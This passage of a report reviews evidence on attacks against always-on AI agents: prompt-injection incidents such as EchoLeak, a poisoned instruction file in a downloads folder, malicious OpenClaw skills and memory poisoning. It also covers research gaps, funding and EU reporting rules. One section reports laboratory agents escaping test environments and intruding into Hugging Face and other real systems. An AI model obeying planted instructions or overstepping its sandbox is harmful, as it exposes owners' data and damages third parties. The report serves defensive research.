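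Attempts to influence agents by talking to them have sometimes had little success outside the laboratory. A researcher at the security company Tenable posted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, and tried to get other agents to reveal information about their computers or run a command. He reported "minimal success", though some did give information. Many Moltbook accounts may have belonged to people or spam programs, so the result is weak evidence of the success rate against real agents. It does show why a success rate from a benchmark in which every target is an agent with suitable tools can't simply be multiplied by the number of agents online.

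*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* reports that, within days of Moltbook's launch, researchers found a wrong database setting that had exposed the records of more than 32,000 registered agents, including private messages and access keys. As with the open control pages, an attacker would not have had to deceive a model to get in.

### Two incidents before AI agents

Incident reports, unlike counts and telemetry, can establish that a complete attack happened to a system in use. Two older cases, a demonstration and a crime, are useful for comparison.

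In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist, who had agreed to a demonstration, was driving it on a motorway. They entered through the entertainment system's mobile connection, reached the network that carries commands to the engine and brakes, and disabled the accelerator. The attack didn't spread from car to car, but many vehicles on the same mobile network had the same weakness. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million of them. The mobile operator blocked the route the researchers had used, and owners received new software on a USB stick or from a dealer.

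This test on a real vehicle on a public road proved that an outsider could cause physical harm. It led to a repair before any known criminal use of the flaw, and the recall gives a reliable count of the vehicles affected. The test does not show how likely criminals were to attempt the same thing.

Mirai, malware created for criminal use, infected home routers, cameras and video recorders in 2016 by logging in with factory passwords that owners had never changed. Each infected device then searched for others to infect. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) estimated that about 600,000 devices were infected at the peak. The operators used them to flood other computers with traffic. In October 2016, an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and other services hard to reach.

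Restarting a device removed Mirai from its memory, but a device that still had its factory password could be infected again within minutes. Most owners had no reason to restart an infected camera, since it kept working and the attacks harmed other people. SecurityScorecard's Jeremy Turner expects someone to build a similar network from exposed OpenClaw installations. An agent would be worth more than a camera to whoever ran that network, because it holds keys to other services.

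### EchoLeak

In June 2025, the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's mail and files. The attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions, which took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Copilot could then pass confidential material to the attacker, even though the employee had not opened the email or clicked on a link.

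The attack could not spread by itself, but an attacker could have sent the same email to many organisations. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no customer who had been harmed. EchoLeak is therefore a demonstration against a widely used product, not an observed theft. The delay between the email and its effect resembles a sleeper channel, but Copilot was answering a person's question rather than acting on its own, and the email waited in the mailbox rather than in the assistant's memory.

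Demonstrations of this kind have become common. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four from ten days in July 2026, against targets ranging from Anthropic's browser extension to an agent's stored memory. That four separate teams succeeded is good evidence that the weakness is general. However, the teams were looking for it in systems they had chosen, so the frequency of such announcements measures how active researchers are.

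### Criminal attacks on agents in 2026

The fake skills are the best-documented criminal attacks on an always-on agent. An attack starts when the owner or the agent installs what looks like a useful tool. Criminals publish the same malware in the marketplace under many names, and it steals the owner's passwords or secretly uses the computer to mine cryptocurrency. Deleting a skill from the marketplace doesn't clean the machines that already have it, and the owner must also replace every password and key the agent could read. Several companies have independently found such skills, but it is unknown how many people have been harmed by them.

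Ordinary malware can also steal from an agent without attacking the model. OpenClaw kept keys and conversation histories in unencrypted files. In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks data-stealing malware, reported that one such program had taken a user's OpenClaw settings and access token from an infected computer. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* says that makers of such malware quickly adapted it to look for OpenClaw's files, but the program in Hudson Rock's case seems to have taken them in a general sweep of the disk. Besides the owner's passwords, the thief got descriptions of what the agent was allowed to do and what it knew about its owner.

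On 22 February a criminal on the forum BreachForums advertised access to a compromised computer on which a chief executive ran OpenClaw, a personal agent. Claw Times attributes the case to OpenClaw's design, but the advertisement doesn't establish how the seller got in, and an anonymous seller has an obvious reason to exaggerate. The advertisement is better evidence that criminals think a personal agent raises the price of a stolen computer.

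The incident most similar to the attacks in the experiments involved a coding agent. Such agents look for a file of instructions, usually written by the project's developers, in the folder where they start work. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the company Forever Security found a malicious instruction file in a customer's downloads folder. It looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for the agent to install malware and hand over access tokens. The company says it intervened before any serious damage was done.

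Forever Security could not determine how the file arrived but assumes that a compromised website delivered it through the browser. Its researchers later reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They argue that neither company has a fault to patch, since the agents are meant to follow such files. They advise owners not to start an agent in the downloads folder and to read any instruction file they didn't write. Forever Security sells protection against such attacks, and nobody else has confirmed its account. If the account is accurate, the attack resembles a sleeper channel, except that the browser, not the agent, stored the text.

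Two waves of self-spreading malware in May and June affected many more people. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, produced in partnership with the security organisation OWASP, gives these details:

| | First wave, Mini Shai-Hulud | Second wave, Miasma |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | More than 170 compromised software packages | 32 altered packages from Red Hat |
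| Confirmed effects | Two OpenAI employees' devices compromised, limited credentials stolen | 73 Microsoft code repositories disabled |
| Response | OpenAI replaced its certificates | GitHub took the repositories offline |

The malware used the configuration files of coding assistants, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, as a way to run again later. This is a criminal use of an agent's persistent state, which Chen and colleagues tested as a target in the laboratory. SC Media describes these files as an opportunity for repeated infection but doesn't report how often reinfection happened. The packages in the first wave had a combined 518 million downloads, but that measures their popularity, not the number of victims.

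### Intrusions by laboratories' own agents

In 2026 some AI agents entered outside systems without any attacker directing them. In July, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and ran code on 41 of its servers. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected. Google, Meta and Anthropic also acknowledged intrusions, which they attributed to test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet. In Anthropic's case, a software package that its agent published ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Because the developers disclosed these cases themselves, they are better documented than most crimes. They are weak evidence of how easily an outsider could take over an agent, since the agents themselves were the intruders,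 but they confirm that an agent can cause real damage with the access it has or finds.

### What goes unreported

An attack enters the public record only if somebody notices it, recognises the cause and decides to publish. If N agents are in use, a share c of them has been compromised and a share r of those cases becomes public, the number of reports is

R = N × c × r.

If there were 100,000 agents and ten public reports, it could equally be that ten agents were compromised and every owner reported it, or that 1,000 were compromised and only 1% of their owners did. For personal agents, the reporting rate is unknown, and so is the total number, because scans miss agents behind private networks. The number of public reports therefore can't be turned into a rate of attack.

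Some attacks are also easier to detect than others. Antivirus companies have samples of data-stealing programs and can recognise one inside a skill, but they have nothing comparable to look for in a poisoned memory note. Ordinary malware may therefore be prominent in the 2026 incidents because criminals prefer it, or only because defenders know how to find it. None of these reports traces a complete sleeper channel to a real victim, but that is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because these attacks are designed to leave nothing unusual to see.

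Agents that work without trouble are underreported, which causes the opposite error. Someone whose agent has sorted mail for six months without incident rarely publishes an account of it, and no security company has a reason to collect such accounts. A company that finds 575 malicious skills issues a report, but one that checks 575 skills and finds none probably doesn't. Most of the figures for 2026 come from businesses that sell protection, which influences what gets measured and published, though it doesn't make the figures false.

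Some harm is recorded as a different kind of incident. If the home agent pays a criminal because its memory contains a false account number, the owner will probably complain to the bank. The bank will record the case as payment fraud, and nobody may ever look at the agent's memory.

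## Literature reviews and practitioner surveys: what research is missing

Researchers can partly make up for the limits of incident reports by attacking complete systems themselves. Since 2023, European and British authorities have published several reviews of AI security research, and each reports an important gap.

A finding that research is missing needs a standard of comparison, because the number of papers on a topic doesn't show how many would be enough. It is more useful to know what share of the relevant studies tested a complete system, or which unstudied questions the people who run these systems need answered.

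### ENISA's five proposals

In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Research*, Ntalampiras, Misuraca and Rossel (2023) listed research gaps for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. They compiled the list in 2021, mainly from existing publications, and outside experts checked the results in 2022 and 2023. The list covers both the security of AI systems and the use of AI to protect other systems, such as programs that learn to detect intruders on a company's network. Research on such programs may not help protect an AI agent from prompt injection.

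Most of the 12 gaps concern machine learning in general, such as building models from less data or removing bias. Three matter directly for always-on systems. Detectors have to adapt when normal behaviour changes, for example when an owner gives the home agent new tasks. They also have to distinguish attacks from faults, because a vehicle whose reported position suddenly jumps may only have a failing receiver. Finally, engineers need models of how a weakness in one physical system affects others that depend on it.

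ENISA turned its findings into five proposals for research funding and labelled each by type.

| Research need | ENISA's label |
|---|---|
| Test beds for security tools based on machine learning | AI for cybersecurity |
| Penetration-testing tools that use AI | AI for cybersecurity |
| Standard frameworks for assessing privacy and confidentiality | AI for security |
| Training for practitioners with real-world scenarios | AI training |
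| An observatory for AI and cybersecurity threats | AI for cybersecurity |

Four of the five labels refer to using AI for security, and none refers to securing AI, although the study set out to cover both. The labels are slightly narrower than the work they describe, since the privacy frameworks would also protect a model's training data. Even so, a government could fund all five without funding any research that tests attacks on a running agent or vehicle.

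In their proposal for test beds, Ntalampiras and colleagues write that much research aims for the best accuracy in a simulated environment, which usually doesn't reflect performance in real conditions. They are describing tools such as intrusion detectors, and they don't say how many studies they have in mind. Their remark shows that the problem exists in a neighbouring field, but we need separate evidence to know whether it also exists in research on securing AI.

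### Defences tested only in the laboratory

Some of that evidence comes from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also commissioned the 2024 assessment that separates AI weaknesses from software weaknesses. *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, written for DSIT by Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues at Queen's University Belfast, reviews work on securing AI but not work on using AI for security. The team searched two academic databases and Google for publications from 2013 to 2023, found about 18,000, and selected 415 for analysis. Of these, 323 were academic papers and the rest came from industry, governments and standards bodies.

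About 60% of the academic papers assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model, and 25% that the attacker could easily interfere with its training. Most studied only image recognition, where attacks are simple to generate. Researchers had tested the defences in laboratories on academic data sets. The team found no evaluation "in the wild" and no evidence that anyone had deployed the defences, though a few studies used realistic test beds or simulators.

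This is the most direct support for the claim that applied research is scarce, but the team's selection of papers probably exaggerates the shortage. The team included academic papers only from leading conferences and journals, which it notes expect theory rather than implementation, so it would find few applied papers even if many were published elsewhere. Its search terms for the academic databases included "white-box attacks" (attacks by someone who knows the model completely) and the names of several laboratory defences, but nothing about vehicles, incident response or recovery.

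The finding about evaluation in the wild also concerns defences and shouldn't be extended to attacks, since researchers had already fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving in 2019. Still, the selected papers represent a decade of the field's most prestigious work, so if none of them tested a defence on a system in everyday use, that is a serious gap.

Practical advice on AI security has a similar weakness. In *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations*, another review for DSIT, Garraghan (2024) found 45 different recommendations in 67 publications. Many came from only a few sources. The review found few empirical studies of vulnerabilities and little information on how to carry out the advice. One recommendation is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one so that manipulated inputs affect the small model less. Garraghan cites four publications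 for it, along with research from 2016 that found weaknesses in it. Several publications can repeat the same advice without any of them testing it on a running system.

Garraghan runs Mindgard, an AI security company that would gain from greater concern about the subject. He chose the academic papers partly by his own judgement of their impact, and deliberately took one example of each approach instead of every variant. This method partly explains why so few papers support a recommendation. It is less likely to explain the lack of empirical studies, because he gave priority to experiments and, where possible, to tests of AI in actual use.

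### What a count of papers can show

A later review for DSIT covered far more papers. According to Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research*, the university's team used data-driven methods to identify more than 9,100 peer-reviewed sources published since 2020 and to extract their main themes. It reported five gaps:

- ways to guarantee the integrity of the data that AI systems use;
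- the security of the infrastructure beneath generative and agentic AI;
- risks to and from end users, including people who rely on false or malicious answers;
- the origins of third-party models and how their developers trained them;
- the safe disposal of AI systems at the end of their life.

The team also described agents as an emerging threat with significant gaps in research, and expected more work on them as their use spreads.

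Extracting themes from thousands of papers can show which subjects researchers neglect, but it is less suited to showing whether the existing studies tested a bare model or a working product. DSIT had also asked the team to look for blind spots, and a team asked to do that is unlikely to report that there are none. The same is true of ENISA's study, whose purpose was to identify research needs. These reviews are therefore better evidence of which subjects lack research than of how large the shortage is across the field.

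Vasudevan, Piazza and colleagues at the University of Greenwich wrote *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI* (2026) for the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport. They screened 14,561 academic records, and only 43 met their criteria. They also reviewed 172 documents from outside academia and analysed activity on GitHub and Hugging Face. They found significant gaps in the evidence, particularly on how people govern open-source AI at its source.

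The share of relevant studies in a search, such as 43 out of 14,561, doesn't measure scarcity because it depends on the search terms and the definition of "relevant". A broader search term can double the number of records without adding or removing a relevant study, which halves the share. A stricter definition lowers the share by reducing the number of studies that qualify. The table compares the figures from three reviews.

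| Review | Subject | Records found | Included | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez del Rincon and colleagues | Security of AI | about 18,000 | 415 | 2.3% |
| Chu | Security of AI agents | 1,634 | 116 | 7.1% |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | Open-source software and AI | 14,561 | 43 | 0.3% |

The share for agents more likely reflects Chu's use of more specific search terms than how well researchers have covered the subject. If it measured coverage, agents would be the best covered of the three subjects, which is implausible for such a new technology.

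The number of included papers has the same problem. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers 85 papers and attributes this modest total to the youth of the field. That may be right, but a narrow search of a mature field could also produce 85. The review does better than most on consistency. It reports Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

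κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Correcting for chance agreement matters in a literature review because reviewers reject most records. Two people who each rejected 99% of records at random would agree about 98% of the time, but their kappa would be close to zero. The review's kappa values are 0.88 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers could agree this closely and still be applying the wrong criterion.

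Chu sorted the surveyed papers into a grid of seven parts of an agent by four timescales, which produced 144 entries because some papers belong in several cells. The six cells for slow attacks on groups of agents, their suppliers and their governance contain nine entries, or 6.3%. A completely even spread, which nobody would expect, would put about 31 there. Seven of the 28 cells contain no defence, and researchers have documented attacks in three of them. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that work across sessions.

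Chu sorted the papers alone and doesn't claim that any count is accurate to better than one paper, so a cell shown as empty might contain one. Errors that small wouldn't change the broad pattern. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a review of 66 studies. They looked closely at 22 experiments whose researchers had released code, data or other materials. Most tested prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned memory or attacks through tools. Fewer dealt with human oversight or compromises that persist across sessions, and 16 of the 22 tested a single agent working alone.

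Baek and colleagues say the gaps they identify apply to the studies they selected, not to all research. The requirement that materials be public excludes some experiments, including many by companies. The two reviews also overlap, so neither independently confirms the other.

### What practitioners say they lack

Literature reviews can't show whether the missing research would be useful to anyone. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations that used machine learning, most of them in fields such as finance, health care, government and cybersecurity. At each organisation they spoke to the developer responsible for the models and the person responsible for security, though in small firms one person sometimes held both roles.

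Of the 25 organisations that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, though the paper's introduction reports the figure as 25 out of 28. Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were already secure against such attacks because large companies had released them.

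The interviewers also asked which attack would harm the organisation most.

| Attack | Organisations that chose it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | 10 |
| Stealing the model | 6 |
| Reconstructing private data from the model | 4 |
| A hidden backdoor in the model | 4 |
| Finding out whose data the model trained on | 3 |
| Inputs altered to cause errors | 2 |
| Physical objects altered to cause errors | 0 |

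The answers add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could choose only one, so there is evidently a counting error. The ranking is a poor match for the research that Martinez del Rincon and colleagues reviewed, much of which concerns altered images. However, it measures which attacks organisations feared, not which they had experienced. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning came first partly because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages. None of the organisations had cars or drones, which probably explains the zero for physical attacks, and a vehicle manufacturer would have answered differently.

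*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) summarises a second interview study with a similar finding. Boenisch and colleagues questioned 72 people and concluded that practitioners knew little about security and privacy threats because their employers prioritised making the product work. Both sets of interviews predate the spread of always-on agents, so they show that practical knowledge was already scarce, but they do not show what the owner of an agent needs now.

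Newer surveys are larger and come from vendors. HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), based on responses from more than 500 security professionals, reports that encryption and secure deployment are becoming common, while adversarial testing, monitoring of running systems and incident response for AI remain uneven. HiddenLayer sells AI security products. Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of a data-protection company, surveyed 1,625 IT and security leaders. Eighty per cent said they could observe their agents well, yet 86% expected the spread of agents to outpace security guardrails within a year. Both answers are opinions, and they are compatible because the second is a forecast. Neither survey establishes how often attacks succeed.

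The supply of specialists is also small. DSIT's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025) found 66 firms in the UK that offered security for AI systems. Only 14 specialised in it, with a median of 16 UK staff, while 93 firms specialised in software security. Half of the AI security specialists had raised a total of £82 million in outside investment over about five years, compared with £828 million for 15 of the software security specialists.

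The market study used a language model, with human checks, to classify firms by their website text, a method DSIT describes as experimental. It may have included firms that advertise "LLM security" but have never tested an agent, and missed large consultancies that have tested many but don't mention the subject. The figures also date from around the end of 2024, before OpenClaw existed. They suggest that there were few experienced testers for hire, which is only indirect evidence of a shortage of research.

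### The case against a shortage

Research on agents has grown quickly since most of these reviews were published. Chu's chart shows 31 papers from 2025 and 22 from the first four months of 2026, a rate that would more than double the annual total. Some of this growth comes from Chu's selection rules, which required at least 20 citations for older preprints but not for recent ones, and admitted 26 papers because they dealt with neglected areas. The survey gives the number of papers since January 2025 as 44 in one place, but the chart's figures add up to 53.

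Research on OpenClaw also shows this growth. OpenClaw became popular only in early 2026, and within months researchers had used it, or agents modelled on it, to test planted memories, attacks triggered by schedules, detection from operating-system records and the repair of corrupted files. *MemSecBench* follows an attack from planting a memory to its later use, which no benchmark in Chu's survey did. This work includes tests of persistent attacks on complete agents, so a claim in early 2026 that nobody had run such tests would soon have been out of date.

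Companies also do applied work that never reaches a journal. Chu's search left out talks at the hacker conferences DEF CON and Black Hat, vendors' security advisories and most reports by red teams (people who attack a system on its owner's behalf), so Chu warns that the survey's 18 defence papers are not a list of the defences in use. Anthropic's published results against Gray Swan's adaptive attacker are one example of such work, and there is probably much more.

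The amount of unpublished security research is hard to estimate, because the companies that know have reasons not to say. OpenUK's *Security and Vendor response* (2026) reports that some open-source security work now goes to paying members before the public. The argument for this is that publication currently helps attackers faster than it helps defenders. According to OpenUK, no vendor publishes how long its fixes take to reach the public version, or what share of its findings lead to a public fix.

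Unpublished work weakens the claim that nobody knows how to test these systems. But owners of home agents can't use results that a company keeps to itself, and outside researchers can't check them. The shortage of public applied research could therefore be real even if the large developers test their products thoroughly.

### Which gaps remain

The clearest remaining gap is research on systems that run for long periods. Chu found little work on slow or persistent attacks, as did Baek and colleagues, and the newer experiments mostly cover two sessions rather than a year of use.

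By 2022, research on complete systems was common for drones and speech recognition but not for automated driving. Experiments on agents now often run the complete software, though with test accounts and without real owners. Research on defences lags behind research on attacks. Chu's survey includes 64 papers on attacks and 18 on defences, and some of the most carefully reasoned designs, such as the provenance gate, have no published trial on a live agent.

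The gap in testing defences against adaptive attacks has narrowed. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences in 2025, and hundreds of people have since attacked agents in paid competitions. But Baek and colleagues still list limited adaptive testing among the main weaknesses of the work they reviewed. New defences appear faster than outsiders can attack them, so the gap may reopen with each one.

Siva Kumar and colleagues called in 2020 for research on recovery, including incident response playbooks and forensic methods for compromised models. Experiments on backups and memory repair have begun this research, but they usually start with a known clean copy or a known poisoned entry, which the owner of a real system may not have.

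Researchers have studied decommissioning the least. When the owner of the home agent stops using it, its access tokens may remain valid and its backups may still contain years of private mail. A scheduled task on another service may keep running, and a second-hand vehicle or speaker may still be linked to its previous owner's accounts. Recovery tests don't cover this, because they aim to return the agent to service. Researchers could test it fairly simply by retiring an agent according to its instructions and then checking what an outsider could still reach.

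Independent replication is also rare, although it can change the conclusions substantially. When Wang, Xie and colleagues tried published sign attacks on production cars, almost all of them failed. Many of the agent defences from 2026 have results only from their designers. Baek and colleagues point out that releasing code lets others inspect an experiment but doesn't mean anyone has repeated it, and that incomplete records of an agent's state make repetition harder.

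### Why these gaps exist

Lack of access explains some of the gaps in research. Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC, 2026) found that organisations increasingly build their AI systems from components outside their control, such as cloud services and other companies' models. This makes it hard for them to trace where components came from and to maintain security controls. If an organisation can't inspect all of the system it runs, an outside researcher is even less likely to be able to. Wang and colleagues could not find out why their signs did not work on some cars, because the software was secret. By contrast, OpenClaw's code is public, and it has attracted an unusual amount of applied research, though its great popularity may also be a reason.

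Cost is a good explanation for vehicles, since research cars are expensive and a crash during a test is dangerous. It explains less about agents. Matsuoka's planned study needs at least 200 runs per condition with 50 harmless exchanges in each, or 10,000 exchanges. Suppose that an owner has 20 exchanges a day with an agent. The 50 exchanges then represent two and a half days of use. A simulated year would take

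200 × 20 × 365 = 1,460,000 exchanges

for each condition, 146 times as many. At an assumed price of one cent per exchange, the bill would rise from $100 to $14,600. A study with many conditions would be too expensive for some university groups, but a large company could easily pay for it. Rapid change in the software is a further deterrent. A study that followed real agents for a year would report on a version that few people still used.

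Publication incentives probably matter too, though the evidence is thin. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues observe that leading venues expect theoretical contributions. In their sample, academics working without outside partners wrote 70% of the papers. A researcher whose career depends on such venues has little reason to spend a year testing somebody else's defence. But the observation comes from papers those venues accepted, and showing that the venues reject applied work would require data on submissions and rejections.

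The evidence that legal risk holds back research is weaker still. It comes mainly from Hamad and Steinhorst's list of obstacles to producing attack data for vehicles, which includes legal requirements. They know the field, but their list doesn't show how many studies the law has prevented. Researchers who drop a project on a lawyer's advice rarely publish that fact, so a survey of security researchers about abandoned projects would be a better way to find them than a literature review.

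## Test beds, incident sharing and standards

Public funding can pay for tests that most researchers can't afford, and a legal duty to report can make companies disclose information they would otherwise keep to themselves. Governments have started to use both and have also backed security standards for AI. Most of these schemes are new, so there is far more evidence of what they have set up than of their effects.

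### Attacking military vehicles in the field

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two programmes on attacks against machine learning. One of them, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), began around 2020 and developed defences and a public software test bed, Armory, for comparing them under the same conditions. Armory works mainly with data sets and simulations, so it can't show how a real vehicle would respond.

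The newer programme, SABER, is meant to close that gap. DARPA's *SABER* says that nobody has demonstrated the known attacks in operational settings, which leaves the risks to battlefield systems "largely unknown". This claim concerns military use, since civilian researchers had already fooled production cars and consumer drones. SABER is building a red team to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years. The team will combine physical attacks on AI with conventional hacking and electronic warfare, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*.

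Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work concentrated on the model and neglected the surroundings, the sensors and the data links. Shen and colleagues made the same criticism of research on automated driving. The article describes a plan of about two years, in which the team prepares for four months and then spends nine months on exercises with ground vehicles to establish baseline measurements for both attackers and defenders. The team then repeats the work with drones and documents its methods.

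Three contracts are public. BidPulsar, a site that copies government award notices, lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin dated 1 February 2026. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced $4 million in May for software and field tests. The three contracts total about $12.6 million. If the schedule started with the Lockheed Martin award, the exercises with ground vehicles would end around March 2027 and those with drones around December 2027. The lack of published results in October 2026 is therefore not evidence of whether the programme is working.

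Bastian says SABER focuses on "classic machine learning" while industry works on language models, so SABER will probably produce little about poisoned agent memory. The armed forces may also classify its most useful findings.

### British funding for agent security

The UK government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) in November 2024 with £8.2 million from its Integrated Security Fund (LASR, 2024). Its partners include Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the Alan Turing Institute and Plexal, an innovation company that runs the laboratory's work with industry.

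In 2025 LASR ran a programme on AI agents for small British companies, with support from the network equipment maker Cisco. It covered three topics: how agents find and authenticate one another, how they retrieve an organisation's data, and how to protect the platforms they run on (LASR, 2025). LASR names memory poisoning as a threat under the first two. Cisco promised participants funding, mentoring and a secure test bed, which a small company would struggle to build alone. A later call dealt with AI supply chains. Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups set to strengthen critical AI* lists monitoring AI in critical national infrastructure among the call's subjects.

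LASR says the agent programme helped companies develop and refine their approaches, and that its first programme, Validate, influenced the later ones. Neither account includes measurements. Better evidence would be how many products failed in the test bed, what their makers changed and whether the same attacks worked afterwards.

The £5 million Challenge Fund of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) awards up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. At the price assumed in the previous section, simulating a year of an agent's use costs $14,600 per condition, so one full grant could pay for more than ten conditions, excluding salaries. A lack of money alone therefore doesn't explain why long tests are missing. The fund covers AI misuse and the protection of critical systems generally, and applicants may have preferred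 other subjects.

AISI also tests models itself. A minister said in a written answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that these tests had found many vulnerabilities, which developers then addressed before release. This is the most direct claim that any of the British schemes has had an effect, but the minister gave no figures and didn't say whether the fixes survived new attacks.

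### Catalogues of attacks and flaws

MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. In February 2026, MITRE broke reported OpenClaw incidents down into steps and matched each step to a technique. Direct and indirect prompt injection, the use of an agent's tools and changes to its configuration came up repeatedly. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls such techniques chokepoints because attackers rely on them and blocking one could disrupt several attacks.

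The common vocabulary helps companies recognise that they have seen the same attack. But how often a technique appears in the cases is weak evidence of how often criminals use it, because the cases became known in OpenClaw's first weeks and include O'Reilly's demonstration with a poisoned skill. MITRE itself uses an attack's maturity as a stand-in for its likelihood.

MITRE also has a scheme called AI Incident Sharing, which could collect cases that never reach the press. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on news reports, so they miss such cases. In the UK, the minister had been asked how AISI systematically receives information about incidents in critical infrastructure. The minister described AISI's cooperation with AI developers but named no reporting channel for the organisations that run the systems.

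Some researchers limit what they share. Dziemian and colleagues sent each developer the successful attacks on its own models and gave the full data from their competition to AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This keeps working attacks away from criminals, but it also prevents most outside researchers from using them to test new defences. Poireault (2026) reports in *Infosecurity Europe* that OWASP, a software security non-profit, created an Agentic Research Council in June 2026 to connect academic work with practice.

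For decades, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system has given each publicly known software flaw a number, so that scanners, suppliers and customers can all refer to the same flaw. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that OWASP's annual review of agents consisted mainly of plausible threats in 2025, but the 2026 edition cites CVEs, suppliers' advisories or breaches for nearly every category of risk.

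OWASP's advisory counts are a poor guide to which agent is safest. Among the 53 agent projects it tracks, the workflow platform n8n has the most advisories, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22. Yet the study of OpenClaw described earlier covered 470 advisories from less than three months. Either OWASP's list leaves out OpenClaw or the two sources count advisories differently.

CVEs suit a flaw that a supplier can fix in a particular product. EchoLeak has one because Microsoft could close the route that let an email make Copilot leak data. CVEs are less suited to a model's general tendency to follow planted instructions, which affects many products and has no patched version, or to a poisoned memory note, which exists only in one owner's agent and stays there after a software update. Rapid releases also make it hard for owners to tell which versions a CVE affects, and the identifier is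 of little use if they can't. One project in OWASP's survey averaged a new version every eight hours.

### What a report on an agent should record

Suppose that the owner of the home agent discovers the scheduled health check after three weeks. A report that says only "prompt injection led to data theft" would not help anyone find the same attack elsewhere or decide which defence would have stopped it. An investigator would need four kinds of information:

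- *Stored state.* A copy of the memory, instructions, skills and schedules from before anyone cleaned them, with the time of each change. Here it would contain the note about the email and the recurring job.
- *Sources read.* What entered the model's context before each change, and who sent it. Without this, the owner's request looks like the origin of the attack.
- *Actions taken.* Every tool call with its details, including the address that received the reports, and any approval the owner gave.
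- *Permissions held.* What the agent was allowed to do at the time, including permissions it didn't use. These determine which passwords the owner has to replace.

The report should also give the versions of the agent software and the model, because success rates differ so much between models.

The source of the text is essential because Chen and colleagues found the same sequence, reading a file and then writing a note, in normal sessions. An owner who deletes the suspicious note before copying it may destroy the best evidence.

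Such a report would contain a lot of private mail. An organisation could share the sequence of events and replace names and message texts with labels such as "unknown sender", but this would hide some details that another defender might need. Owners of personal agents have no tools for this redaction and no obvious place to send the result.

### Europe's reporting duty

Until recently, companies shared information about flaws mostly by choice. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes how the EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes reporting a legal obligation. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of connected hardware and software sold in the EU have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA through a single online platform. *Eighteen Days to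 CRA Reporting* (2026), an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, confirms that the platform opened on 11 September.

*Cyber Resilience Act: new obligations for digital products from September 2026* lists short reporting deadlines, with an early warning due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. For a vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

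The duty should help most with flaws in an agent's conventional software. It has several limits for the attacks described in this report:

- ComplexDiscovery quotes the legal definition, which requires "reliable evidence" of exploitation by a malicious actor. A researcher's demonstration doesn't meet it, so EchoLeak would probably not have been reportable as an exploited vulnerability, given that Microsoft knew of no customer who had been harmed.
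- The duty begins when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. The evidence of a poisoned memory is on the owner's computer, and the owner has no duty to report it.
- Vehicles that fall under the EU's type-approval rules are outside the Act. Smart speakers with voice assistants are inside it.
- Open-source software has partly separate rules. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) explains that "stewards", organisations that support such software without selling it, must report to the extent that they are involved in developing a product. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* indicates that this duty starts later than the manufacturers'.

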